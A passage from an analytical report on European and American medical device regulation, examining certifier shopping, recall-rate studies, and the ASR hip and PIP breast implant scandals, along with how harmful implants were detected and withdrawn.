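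A stricter certifier might still have missed the battery failures. A trial would have had to run for more than three years to reveal most of those seen at the German centre, and few regulators would hold back a pacemaker that long. But a larger trial could have measured the risk of perforation, and the German bodies found that kind of evidence lacking. The underlying idea was not a bad one, as leadless pacemakers have since gained wide acceptance.

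Nanostim is the clearest known case of a device that one certifier refused and another passed. The BBC did not name the German bodies or give the dates of their decisions, so it is uncertain whether St. Jude went to BSI because of the refusals. BSI was also a large, established body rather than an obscure one with a reputation for leniency, and two competent reviewers can disagree about thin evidence.

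### How often manufacturers shopped around

Nobody seems to have counted how many manufacturers switched notified bodies after a refusal, or chose one because it was lenient. The few figures on refusals come from the bodies themselves. A Hungarian body told the undercover reporters that its clients rarely "if ever" failed. An expert at TÜV Austria told Schouten's team that only one of 250 sets of product documents had not passed. TÜV Austria later explained that manufacturers regularly had to correct faults during the review, and that only one had given up.

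A refusal rate of one in 250 could have several causes. A body might approve nearly everything because it checks very little, or because it makes clients fix each fault before it decides. It might also be so well known for strictness that manufacturers with weak evidence never apply.

The evidence that manufacturers moved between bodies is slightly better. In its reply to the Dutch programme Radar, published as *Reactie*, BSI wrote that transfers from other notified bodies had made it aware of "variable application of the requirements by a few". BSI had a commercial interest in criticising its competitors. These manufacturers were also moving to BSI, so if it was as strict as it claimed, they were probably not looking for the least demanding reviewer.

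Cranberry pills show how one lenient certificate led to others. In 2012 a Dutch engineer, Maikel Hendriks, obtained a CE certificate from ECM, a notified body in Aachen, for a cranberry pill against urinary infections. European food-safety decisions had barred Ocean Spray and other companies from making similar claims for their cranberry products, but did not cover medical devices. Competitors soon got certificates for cranberry pills from bodies in France and Britain, ICIJ reports, and the Commission did not close the loophole until 2017. This was regulatory arbitrage in a real market, although patients probably risked a useless pill rather than a dangerous implant.

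By 2018 the number of notified bodies had fallen from 78 to 58, but there was still no reliable measure of how often they refused devices or how often manufacturers switched between them. No single authority even recorded how many devices had certificates, and estimates ranged from 500,000 to 750,000. To measure how often manufacturers shopped around, researchers would need to follow each device through its enquiries, applications, withdrawals and refusals, but most of these records stayed in the private files of manufacturers and notified bodies.

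## Whether devices launched first in Europe were less safe

To find out whether early launches in Europe harmed patients, researchers need a list of the devices on sale and a record of what went wrong with them. Neither was public in Europe, so researchers had to assemble both themselves, and their answers depend heavily on how they did it.

### The 309 devices

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough study of this question. It covers new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010. The researchers had no register to consult, so they searched news releases and financial filings (TechNewsLit, 2016) and found 309 devices, most of them for the heart and blood vessels. They then searched American, British and German databases for recalls and safety alerts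 up to January 2016.

The FDA had also approved 206 of the 309 devices. Of these, 129 (63%) reached Europe first and 77 reached the United States first. Europe's median lead was one month for devices that went through 510(k) clearance in the United States and 36 months for those that needed a new premarket approval (PMA) there, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*.

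Among devices approved first in Europe, 27% (62 of 232) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% (11 of 77) of those approved first in the United States. One of the devices with an alert or recall was a heart-assist system that could stop without warning. The 232 devices approved first in Europe include 103 that the FDA had not approved.

These percentages ignore how long each device had been on sale. Hwang and colleagues therefore also estimated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly devices in each group have their first problem. They adjusted for year, device type, company size and regulatory route. Devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.2. The interval is wide because only 11 devices in the American group had any problem. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according to Cardiac Rhythm News'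 *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*. The model had a separate term for devices approved only in Europe, so products the FDA might have refused should not explain the result.

Hwang and colleagues classed 75 of the devices as major innovations, for reasons such as using new technology or being meant for a new group of patients. They found published results of the pivotal trial, the main test of whether a device works, for only 37 of these (49%). The publication rate was 7% one year after approval and 37% after five years.

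Harvard University funded Hwang, who had earlier worked for the investment firms Blackstone and Bain Capital. Neither connection gives an obvious motive to find fault with Europe. The sample is a bigger weakness because it came from public announcements and probably missed devices whose makers did not announce their approvals.

### What a recall measures

A recall happens only after someone notices a fault, reports it and persuades a company or regulator to act. Kramer and colleagues give the example of Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The FDA collected 679 reports about it without identifying a specific problem. The recall came three years after approval and three months after doctors published a series of cases.

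Reporting habits also change. In Britain, manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. The rise in notices was surely too large to be explained by more dangerous devices alone. Recall counts also don't measure how many people were hurt. Hwang and colleagues counted software upgrades that fixed a deficiency alongside withdrawals of dangerous implants, and an implant that is harmless but ineffective may never be recalled.

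The chance of detecting a fault depends on the number of patients as well as the time on sale. If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, it will appear about five times among 50,000 patients and probably not at all among 2,000. A device sold on both continents has more patients and more regulators watching it. Europe-only devices may therefore look safer in recall data than they are.

Novelty probably has the opposite effect. A company that launches in Europe first is often selling an early version, and by the time the device reaches America the company may have corrected faults found in European patients. Hwang and colleagues suggest that products introduced earlier in their development are more likely to cause harm. Some of the extra risk would then come from going first anywhere, and Americans would have faced it if the United States had gone first under the same rules. A trial before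 approval doesn't remove that risk, but it limits it to a few hundred volunteers who know that they are taking part in an experiment.

### Recalls after strict review

Recall rates can easily mislead, as American data show. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that the FDA approved or cleared between 2008 and 2017. By the end of 2019, companies had recalled 27% of the 310 devices with premarket approval, the stricter route, and 11% of those with 510(k) clearance. Adjusted for time on the market, the recall rate for devices with premarket approval was 2.7 times that for devices with 510(k) clearance. Their rate of Class I recalls, where there is a reasonable chance of serious injury or death, was 7.3 times as high.

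Strict review is unlikely to have caused the recalls of PMA devices. These devices are riskier to begin with, and the FDA more often requires follow-up studies of them, which reveal faults. Several earlier researchers had instead found that 510(k) devices were more likely to be recalled, and one group put their risk 11.5 times higher. Dubin and colleagues attribute those findings to how the researchers counted devices. Some ignored how many more 510(k) devices there are, and others probably counted every modification of a PMA device as a new device.

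The mix of devices could also distort the comparison with Europe, because Europe's long lead was in devices that needed PMA. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the regulatory route, which should remove much of this distortion, and the adjusted gap was no smaller than the raw one. Without adjustment, the distortion could be large. Dubin and colleagues put the chance of a recall within nine years at 32% for PMA devices and 12.6% for 510(k) devices. If the place of launch made no difference to safety, but 70% of the Europe-first group and 10% of the America-first group were PMA devices, the groups' recall rates would be 26% and 15%, close to what Hwang and colleagues found. The real mix in each group is unclear, but of the devices approved in both Europe and America, 21% had a new PMA and another 37% were supplements to an older one.

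Even PMA, the strictest route, lets many faults through. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on research by Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues, who examined 193 high-risk devices that won PMA between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall and 10% a Class I recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the pivotal studies had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Most of those studies would have ended before a fault as slow to appear as Nanostim's battery failures showed up.

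Better trials may still have caught some dangers. Class I recalls affected 33% of devices whose pivotal study had no control group, compared with 6% of those tested against a control group treated at the same time. Most other features of the devices and their studies did not predict recalls. The difference between the 35% and Hwang's 27% does not show that American devices were worse, because the two studies covered different kinds of device in different years and defined a safety problem differently.

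### The FDA's list and the industry's count

In 2012 the US Congress was debating the renewal of the FDA's device programme, and manufacturers complained that slow American reviews pushed launches abroad. That April an internal FDA report on European approvals leaked to the press (Cohen, *the lack of implant regulation in Europe is finally starting to bite*, 2012). According to *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (FDAnews, 2012), the report listed 12 devices that European patients had received and later proved dangerous or ineffective before they could win American approval. Four had caused significant harm, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard of effectiveness.

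The FDA was defending its own rules in this report, which Fierce Biotech's *FDA trashes European regulatory process* described as counter-lobbying. The FDA picked the 12 devices because they had failed, so they show that the European system let bad devices through, but not how often. The list also leaves out any device that helped Europeans while Americans waited for it.

However, the review by Kramer and colleagues includes a small study in which Ralph Jugo, of a device consultancy, looked at seven devices that the FDA had rejected between 2002 and 2007. Five had European approval, and Jugo found no safety problems reported for them in France, Germany or the United Kingdom. Five devices is a very small sample, though, and the absence of reports is weak evidence where reporting is patchy.

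*EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall, 2011) concluded that earlier approval in Europe did not seem to make patients less safe. AdvaMed, the American device manufacturers' trade association, sponsored the study, though the consultants' employer, the Boston Consulting Group, said it had worked independently. European authorities had filed 1,412 reports of major safety problems between 2005 and 2009. The consultants examined 849 of them, excluded those on diagnostic tests and radiology equipment, and judged that 63 of the rest would have counted as Class I recalls in the United States. Scaling up to account for the unexamined reports gave 105, or 21 a year, about the same as the American figure.

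Davis and colleagues acknowledged that they could not calculate a recall rate, because nobody knew how many devices were on sale in Europe. Their total also combines devices that faced very different rules on the two continents with a much larger number that did not. In Dubin and colleagues' American data, PMA devices account for only 28 of 297 Class I recalls. If laxer review had doubled the serious recalls of such devices in Europe and changed nothing else, the yearly total would have risen from 21 to 23. A count of 63, scaled up by two-thirds, is far too rough to show a difference that small.

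Kramer and colleagues, academics at Harvard Medical School, found 20 studies of the US and European systems up to 2011, and 19 dealt with the FDA. Industry bodies had funded several, including surveys in which companies praised European reviewers. There were almost no rigorous data on Europe, mainly because the notified bodies were secretive. In one British study, researchers asked the makers of 192 recalled devices for the clinical data behind their approval and details of the fault, and four provided the information. Kramer and colleagues could not say which system served patients better.

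### What Austria knew when it was asked to pay

Recalls come late and miss devices that are merely ineffective. Another approach is to compare how much evidence existed when each continent let a device in. The Austrian health ministry commissions the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute for Health Technology Assessment to examine new hospital treatments before they are publicly funded. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014), written by three of the institute's staff, uses its reports to cover ten heart and blood-vessel treatments and 27 CE-marked devices.

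Only seven of the 27 devices had American approval, which had come three to seven years after European approval. Another seven were still in American trials, 12 were neither approved nor in trials there, and one had been withdrawn from sale by its maker. When companies asked Austria to pay for their devices, one to three years after CE marking, the evidence was usually case series without a control group or small randomised trials. FDA approvals were mostly based on larger randomised trials. For the CoreValve, an artificial heart valve that surgeons insert through a blood vessel, the first Austrian report found ten case series of 8 to 86 patients each. The FDA later had a randomised trial of 656 patients.

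For four of the devices, the American application or trial ran into problems. Symplicity, which destroys nerves around the kidney arteries to lower blood pressure, got its CE marking in 2008. In 2014 an American trial with 535 patients met its safety goal but failed to show that the treatment worked. The FDA turned down Watchman, an implant meant to prevent strokes, over safety concerns in 2009, four years after it received the CE marking. Europe approved these devices prematurely, but the ideas behind them were not hopeless, since the FDA approved Watchman in 2015 and a redesigned Symplicity in 2023.

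Wild and colleagues could not see the evidence the notified bodies had reviewed, so they used the evidence in the Austrian reports as a proxy. Those reports came after CE marking, so they probably make the evidence available at the time of marking look stronger than it was, although they may have missed unpublished data. The sample contains only treatments for which someone had sought Austrian funding, and an institute that advises a payer has some reason to be hard on expensive new treatments. However, the size and design of the trials are on record and do not depend on anyone's view of the cost.

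### What the wait was worth for stents

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh the harm of a bad coronary stent against the benefit of getting a good one early, which none of these other studies does. A market-research company supplied their data, which covered monthly prices and sales from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. Universities and business schools in Canada, the United States and India funded the work.

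European doctors could choose among 39 stents in an average month, and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later on average, or 17 months later for the more advanced kind that releases a drug. But Grennan and Town could find a published trial for only 20% of the stents entering Europe, compared with 86% of those entering the United States. The median trial had 280 patients for stents entering Europe and 1,313 for stents entering the United States.

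The study compares stents already on sale in Europe that were going through American trials at the time with those that were not. If the trials taught doctors something useful, European hospitals should have settled on a steadier view of the stents in trials as results came out. Use of those stents did become less erratic and rose on average, while use of the others showed neither change. European doctors learned from the American trials but learned practically nothing from their own use of the stents, probably because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient.

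Grennan and Town then estimated how uncertain doctors were about a new stent's quality after T months of American-style testing on top of the European requirements. On the scale of their model, with their estimates filled in, the uncertainty is

1 / √(10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T)

The 10.4 represents what doctors know about new stents in general, the 18.8 what European testing adds, and the 1.6 what each further month of trials adds. Uncertainty falls from 0.19 with no extra testing to 0.14 after one year and 0.12 after two. The expected loss from choosing a stent that turns out worse than it seemed falls from $560 per stent to $348 and then $252, so the second year of testing reduces this loss by less than half as much as the first.

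They weighed this gain against the delay and the cost of trials, which was $1.6 million a month according to an industry survey. In one version of the model, every stent still enters the market after the longer trials. In another, companies drop stents whose expected profits would not cover the testing. In both versions, the best policy is to test for 16 or 17 months longer than Europe did, which would raise total benefits to patients and companies by 4% to 6%. American practice was close to this optimum.

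When the model includes what Europe learned from American trials at no cost, the gain from stricter European rules shrinks to between 1% and 3%, and the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, European benefits would have fallen by 6.4%. Europe's lighter requirements worked as well as they did partly because American requirements were stricter.

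In an average month, 49% of the stents implanted in Europe were not yet on sale in the United States or never would be. For stents, then, Hwang exaggerated when telling TCTMD that European doctors essentially don't use devices until trial results appear.

The estimate applies to a mature product whose basic safety both systems tested, used by specialists who follow the research closely. Grennan and Town saw no sign that unsafe stents had reached the European market, so their result concerns how well stents worked. The estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. If new stents varied half as much in quality, extra testing would bring almost no benefit, and a longer wait would do more harm if a device had no good alternative. Tracking patients well after a device is sold could replace much of the testing beforehand. If doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra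 cost, total benefits could rise by up to 18% and Europe's lighter entry requirements would be enough.

### Launch order, selection and standards

There is good evidence that differences in regulation led companies to launch high-risk devices in Europe first. Europe's lead was long where the FDA required a new premarket approval (PMA) and negligible where it accepted 510(k) clearance. If companies had gone to Europe first because of its hospitals or prices, the gap should have been similar for both kinds of device. Even so, 77 of the 206 devices that Hwang and colleagues found in both markets reached the United States first.

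The evidence partly supports the selection effect. Stents that entered American trials already looked better, on average, when they arrived in Europe than stents that never entered those trials, so the weaker products tended to stay in Europe, where rules were more lenient. This shows sorting by quality and amount of testing, but sorting by danger is harder to establish. The higher rate of alerts that Hwang and colleagues found could mean that makers of riskier devices favoured Europe, or that faults in ordinary devices were discovered wherever they were first sold. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each manufacturer knew about its device when it chose where to launch.

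These comparisons can't test the standards effect because they contrast two systems without tracking how the rules in either one changed.

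## How harmful implants were detected and withdrawn

Withdrawing a dangerous implant usually starts when a patient has pain or swelling and a surgeon suspects the device rather than the operation. The surgeon or the manufacturer reports the case to a regulator, or a hospital records the repeat operation in a registry. Someone then has to compare the number of failures with the number of devices in use and recognize that the failure rate is too high. The regulator or the manufacturer decides to stop sales, and hospitals have to find and treat the patients who already have the implant.

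Two implants with CE markings, the ASR hip and the PIP breast implant, were found to be harmful and withdrawn in 2010. The hip was badly designed, and the breast implant's maker had secretly filled it with the wrong material.

### A hip tested on a machine

DePuy, a subsidiary of the American company Johnson & Johnson, developed the ASR (articular surface replacement) to compete with the Birmingham hip, a popular implant sold in Europe since 1997. Both had a metal ball moving in a metal cup, which engineers expected to outlast the usual plastic cup in young, active patients. The ASR came in a resurfacing version, which capped the top of the thighbone, and the ASR XL, which replaced it.

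Both versions of DePuy's ASR hip went on sale in Europe in 2003, according to *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011). DePuy had tested them on machines that simulate walking, but the rules did not require a trial in patients because they put such hips in Class IIb. BSI, which also certified the Nanostim pacemaker, was the notified body. Its assessment also got the ASR onto the Australian register, according to the Senate committee report *High revision rates* (Parliament of Australia).

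The FDA regarded hip resurfacing as a new technique and required a clinical trial. Within two years, 4.9% of the trial patients who received DePuy's ASR implant had broken the neck of the thighbone, although experienced surgeons should see a rate of no more than 1% a year. DePuy withdrew its application in 2009. A French health agency reviewed the same results in 2008 and refused to fund the implant, so the American trial also protected some patients in France, but British surgeons continued to use it.

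The XL did reach American patients, through 510(k) clearance. The FDA's *K040627* (2005), a clearance letter for the ASR cup, places the device in the agency's highest risk class but accepts that it is substantially equivalent to older products. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its predecessors back more than fifty years through 95 devices. The American system therefore delayed the XL by two years but gave patients little other protection from it.

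The ASR is a clear case of the launch-order effect, but lenient rules may not have been DePuy's only reason for starting in Europe. The rival it wanted to beat, the Birmingham hip, was already on sale there, and the FDA did not approve that device until 2006.

### How a registry compares hips

A surgeon who implants 50 ordinary hips can expect to replace one or two within five years. With the ASR XL, the number would be four or five. But about 3% of surgeons using ordinary hips would see five or more failures by chance, so one surgeon's results are weak evidence that an implant is defective.

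A joint registry combines the results of many surgeons. In Australia, all hospitals that replace joints report to a national registry, which checks their reports against separate health department records and so captures nearly every hip operation, according to *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement*. The registry measures failure by revision, a further operation to replace or remove part of the implant.

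Suppose surgeons implant 1,000 of a new hip and revise 20 of them in the first year. Only 600 hips enter a second year of follow-up, because some patients have died and others had their operation too recently. Surgeons revise 18 of those 600 in the second year. The share of hips that last two years is

(1 − 20/1,000) × (1 − 18/600) = 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.951

The two-year revision rate is therefore 4.9%. Dividing all 38 revisions by 1,000 would give 3.8%, which is too low because the 1,000 includes hips that have not yet had time to fail. If the rate for other hips of the same type is 2%, the new hip fails about two and a half times as often. Allowing for sampling error, the new hip's rate is in the range of roughly 3.5% to 6.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With only 100 hips and the same failure rates, the range would include 2%.

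The Australian registry calls a device an outlier when its revision rate is more than twice that of comparable devices and the difference is statistically significant. A panel of independent surgeons then reviews the finding. A hip that fails 1.8 times as often as comparable hips is never flagged, and a much worse one is flagged only after enough patients have had it for long enough. An outlier is not always a bad device. Of 76 devices the registry had identified by 2011, only 15 had left the market after review.

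*Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (2011), the registry's analysis, reports a five-year revision rate of 9.3% for the ASR XL, compared with 3.4% for other conventional hips. The resurfacing version of the ASR had a rate of 10.9%, compared with 4.0% for other resurfacing hips.

### Three years from signal to recall

The registry first remarked on the resurfacing hip in its 2006 report, when the difference from other hips was not yet significant. By September 2007 the difference was significant, and the two-year revision rate had reached 5.2%. The registry reported this to the Australian regulator.

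DePuy blamed surgeons' technique for the hip's failures. Johnson & Johnson agreed to supply the implant only to surgeons who took extra training. The Parliament of Australia records that 15 surgeons then stopped using it, while 16 said they would continue. Use fell sharply, which probably spared many patients. But the registry found that surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who did few, so lack of practice was a poor explanation.

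DePuy had similar evidence. At a conference in 2007, one of its engineers reported that 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised levels of metal in their blood after two years. Cohen found that the presentation blamed surgical technique, even though the surgeons who designed the hip had done those operations. In February 2008 the company ran an advertising feature in the *Daily Telegraph* in which a young woman described how the hip had changed her life.

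In September 2008 the registry reported the XL as well. That month the Australian regulator suspended its reviews of such implants until July 2009 to check whether the process was fair to manufacturers. Its expert group did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009. In October 2009 the regulator told Johnson & Johnson that it would have to justify keeping the ASR on sale, and the company withdrew both versions that December. By then the registry had warned the regulator and DePuy 17 times, according to Stephen Graves, the registry's director.

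DePuy gave "declining demand" as a reason for withdrawing the hip from Australia. A commercial withdrawal gives surgeons in other countries no cause for alarm, and sales elsewhere continued for another eight months.

Australia had alerted its foreign counterparts to the resurfacing hip in October 2007, so European regulators had little excuse for being surprised. The registry for England and Wales published its own high figure, 7.5% after three years, in 2009. It did not report the hip to the British regulator until April 2010, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014). That month, surgeons from the north of England asked the regulator to ban the ASR. One of them, Tony Nargol, told Cohen that officials said they would be sued if they banned it. The regulator replied that legal threats would never influence its decisions.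 It issued a general alert about all metal-on-metal hips.

New British figures then put the five-year revision rate at about 12% for the resurfacing hip and 13% for the XL, and DePuy recalled both worldwide in late August 2010. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) reports that around 5,500 were in Australia, and Wienroth and colleagues put the British number at about 10,000.

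The hip was on the market for 85 months, 35 of them after the Australian registry first identified it as an outlier. If sales had been even, surgeons would have implanted about 38,000 of the hips in those 35 months. The true number could be well above or below this, because sales varied and the evidence against the XL came a year later.

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) places the American recall of this hip implant in Class II, the agency's middle category of danger. Studies that compare countries by counting only Class I recalls, the most serious, therefore omit this case, which one senior surgeon called one of the biggest disasters in orthopaedic history.

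### Industrial silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made its silicone breast implants between 2001 and 2010. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them, including 47,000 in Britain, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body based in Cologne, assessed the company's quality system and design file. PIP had one authorised supplier of medical gel but filled implants with cheap industrial silicone that nobody had cleared for use in the body.

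*Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse* explains that the industrial gel contained short molecular chains that leak more easily through an implant's shell. Doctors noticed that the implants were rupturing too often, and the rising rate led to more frequent factory inspections, which uncovered the gel. The French regulator issued an alert on 29 March 2010, and the implants came off the market.

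Ruptures are easy to miss. *MRI for PIP implant rupture* (Helyar, McWilliams and colleagues, 2012) reviewed scans of 145 patients at a London hospital and found ruptures in 30, only four of whom had symptoms. A regulator waiting for complaints would have heard about four patients at most. If doctors sent women with symptoms for scans first, the share of ruptures without symptoms is even higher in the wider population.

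PIP's fraud was a different problem from the lenient certification of the ASR. DePuy sold the hip it had described to BSI, but the rules required too little evidence. A notified body that insisted on a two-year trial in patients might well have seen the fractures that the American trial revealed. PIP sold implants that differed from those described in its file, so even after a successful trial of correctly filled implants, it could have changed the gel the next day. Catching this requires checks during production, such as unannounced visits or laboratory tests of finished implants.

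A company that means to deceive every certifier gains less from choosing among them. The choice may still matter, because a certifier that depends on its client's fees has less reason to look for signs of fraud, as the Gujarat auditors showed. In evidence to British MPs, the BMJ (2012) listed PIP's implant among devices that Europe had approved and the FDA had rejected. That rejection does not show that American reviewers would have noticed that PIP had switched the gel.

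### What TÜV Rheinland should have noticed

TÜV Rheinland argued that it was required to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. A French court rejected this argument in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros in damages. An appeal court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to pay the damages back (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015).

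A German patient's claim for €40,000 led to a ruling on liability by the EU's Court of Justice in February 2017. The manufacturer is responsible first, but national law can also make a notified body liable. According to *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017), the ruling means that a notified body has no general duty to monitor products but must act when there are signs that a device may not comply with the rules.

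The dispute was then about whether there had been such signs. In 2018, just after France's highest court reopened the case, TÜV Rheinland said the fraud was "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found a sign in PIP's own records. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the company had bought far too little gel from its authorised supplier for the number of implants it made, so it must have filled the rest with something else. An auditor could have found this by comparing gel purchases with production counts, without opening any implants.

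The court awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women, although the company's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) stressed that the judges had dismissed many of the claims. Other French appeal rulings that year reached different conclusions. The litigation was back before France's highest court in May 2023, thirteen years after the implants left the market.

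German courts sided with the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, throughout. The last German claim failed in November 2023, after more than 240 decisions in its favour, according to the company's *PIP breast implants* (2023). Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts had also rejected claims. One certificate had given PIP access to the whole European market, but the certifier's liability to a patient depended largely on where she sued.

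The Aix award of €3,000 per woman comes to at least €39 million, 780 times the highest certificate fee that the BMJ's reporters found in 2012. Damages on that scale could make a notified body more careful. Women sued the certifier partly because PIP had gone into liquidation. Johnson & Johnson was rich enough to pay, and in 2013 it offered about 8,000 American ASR patients an estimated $2.47 billion, or roughly $309,000 each. Injuries and legal systems differ, but the threat of damages is least effective at deterring a company that has little to lose.

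### Why reports of harm came late

Regulators had systems for collecting reports of harm long before 2010, but these contributed little to either withdrawal until late in the process. In Australia, manufacturers had to report any revision within ten years of the first operation. By 2011 Johnson & Johnson had sent the regulator 401 reports about the ASR, but only 69 of them arrived before the hip's withdrawal from the Australian market, which the reports should have prompted. Another 193 came in a single batch covering early 2011.

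*Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Tan and colleagues, 2013) compared the systems of the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. All four relied mainly on someone choosing to send in a report. In the United States most reports came from manufacturers, and doctors had no duty to file them and rarely did. Manufacturers also supplied nearly all the reports in Japan, where they had to report events abroad as well. In China hospitals seemed to supply most of them. The public could search the American reports but could not see the central database to which European national authorities passed the reports they received.

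Relying on manufacturers is a weakness when the cause of a failure is disputed. DePuy blamed surgeons for failed hips, and a company that believes this has less reason to treat each case as evidence against its product. Reports also lack a denominator, so sixty-nine failures could be alarming or normal, depending on how many patients have the hip and how often other hips fail. In Britain, outsiders could not count the reports. Cohen's team asked the regulator for those on the ASR, and it refused because European device law made them confidential.

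The joint registry avoided these problems because hospitals recorded every operation, whether or not anyone blamed the implant. It worked for hips because a failed hip implant usually leads to another operation. It would have worked less well for breast implants that rupture without symptoms.

Regulators can also order manufacturers to follow patients after a device goes on sale. Kramer, Tan and colleagues describe a new type of defibrillator that went on sale in Europe in 2009 after a study of 55 patients. The FDA approved it later and required a follow-up study of 1,600 patients. European authorities and notified bodies had no power under the directives to demand such studies. But manufacturers had completed and published only about a third of the studies the FDA ordered eight to ten years after approval, according to research cited in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket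 surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025).

Japan required makers of certain higher-risk devices to apply again three to seven years after approval, and China required renewal every four years. A five-year deadline for the ASR would have fallen in 2008, when the Australian figures were already public, and DePuy would have had to explain them to keep selling. Yet Kramer, Tan and colleagues knew of no device that either country had removed through these reviews. They suggest that manufacturers may deal with problems before the deadline, but it is equally possible that officials approve almost every application. No study had shown that any of the four systems worked better than the others.

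### After sales stop

PIP's fraud came to light about nine years after the company began making these implants, while the Australian registry identified the ASR resurfacing hip as an outlier about four years after its launch. But once the wrong gel was found in PIP's factory, nobody could dispute it, and the French government ordered a recall immediately. DePuy could dispute the registry's statistics for almost three years.

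A withdrawn implant stays in the patient, unlike a hosted AI model, which its developer can switch off, so the first task is to find out who has the implant. The Australian regulator had no list of ASR patients, so it notified the industry and doctors' organisations and left surgeons to tell their patients. Several patients told the Senate committee that they learned of the problem from television or the internet. One woman received a resurfacing hip in November 2008, more than a year after the registry's warning. She suspected the implant only after seeing a programme about metal poisoning, and a surgeon removed it two years after the first operation. Shanghai had a better arrangement, in which more than 100 hospitals linked each implant's identification number to the patient who received it.

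Removing the ASR did not always undo the harm. Metal debris had destroyed muscle and bone around some of the hips, and second operations are riskier and fail more often than first ones. Stuart Cain, an Australian patient, told the committee that his replacement hip snapped within a year because the bone around it had died and the new stem could not attach. Doctors also had not agreed on what level of metal in the blood justified operating on someone who felt well.

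Women with intact PIP implants faced a similar choice, and governments gave them different advice. In December 2011, 21 months after the alert, France recommended removal as a precaution and offered to pay for it. Germany also recommended removal in January 2012, but British experts advised that routine removal was unnecessary. If the London scans were typical, removing every woman's implants would have meant operating on almost four women without a rupture for every woman with one, but waiting for symptoms would have missed most ruptures.

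## How the United States and Japan competed for first launches

Before 2012, many high-risk devices reached European patients years before American ones, and manufacturers blamed the FDA. Japan was similarly worried that South Korea was approving cell therapies faster. The two governments' responses can be used to test the standards effect, because the FDA changed its aims and procedures but kept its legal standard, while Japan changed its law.

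### The aim of being first

Jeffrey Shuren took over the FDA's device centre in 2009. In 2011 he appeared before Congress four times to answer lawmakers who accused the agency of driving American manufacturers overseas by being too slow and demanding. He defended its reviews each time and said, "We don't use our people as guinea pigs in the U.S.," according to a 2018 Associated Press investigation published by WHYY as *U.S. goal to be ‘first’ on devices worries former regulators*.

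Sipp and Sleeboom-Faulkner (2019) trace complaints about an American "drug lag" to a 1973 study, which found that Britain approved drugs faster than the United States and suggested that the delay harmed American patients and companies. Free-market groups have used the lag to argue for weakening the FDA ever since.

In 2012, the year its list of 12 failed European devices leaked, the FDA gave its device centre a new aim of ensuring that Americans have access to high-quality, safe and effective devices of public health importance "first in the world". In its *2018-2020 Strategic Priorities* (2018), the FDA acknowledged that its standard of evidence could discourage manufacturers from coming to the United States early, or at all. It also blamed poor funding and inefficiency, and said that Americans had waited four years or more for some life-saving devices. It promised to make evidence cheaper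 and quicker to produce without lowering the standard, partly by leaving some questions to studies done after a device goes on sale.

The FDA also set a target that, by the end of 2020, more than half of the manufacturers of novel devices for the American market would intend to launch there first or at the same time as in other major markets. It measured intentions because a company that decides to launch in the United States may need several more years to finish its trials and complete the review.

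Between 2018 and 2020 the agency identified 1,090 such manufacturers, and 87% of them answered its questions. The share planning to launch in the United States first or in parallel rose from about 53% to 62%, according to the FDA's *2018-2020 Strategic Priorities Accomplishments*. Even if every company that didn't answer had planned to launch elsewhere first, the share would still have been about 54%.

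The target was easy, though, because the figure for the survey's first year, 53%, already met it. There is no comparable figure from before 2012, so the survey cannot show how much the new aim had changed manufacturers' plans. It also included companies only once they had contacted the agency, so it probably missed those that had ignored the American market. MedTech Dive reported that nearly all of the rise came in 2019 and that changes overseas may have contributed. In Europe, the MDR was about to make CE marking harder to obtain.

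### More approvals and fewer warnings

The Associated Press found that yearly approvals of new devices had more than tripled under Shuren, while warning letters to manufacturers about safety and quality had fallen by about 80%. Peter Lurie, who held senior posts at the FDA from 2009 to 2017, called the agency's new direction "an invitation to a race to the bottom for scientific standards". He argued that an agency trying to outpace countries with weaker requirements would be under pressure to lower its own.

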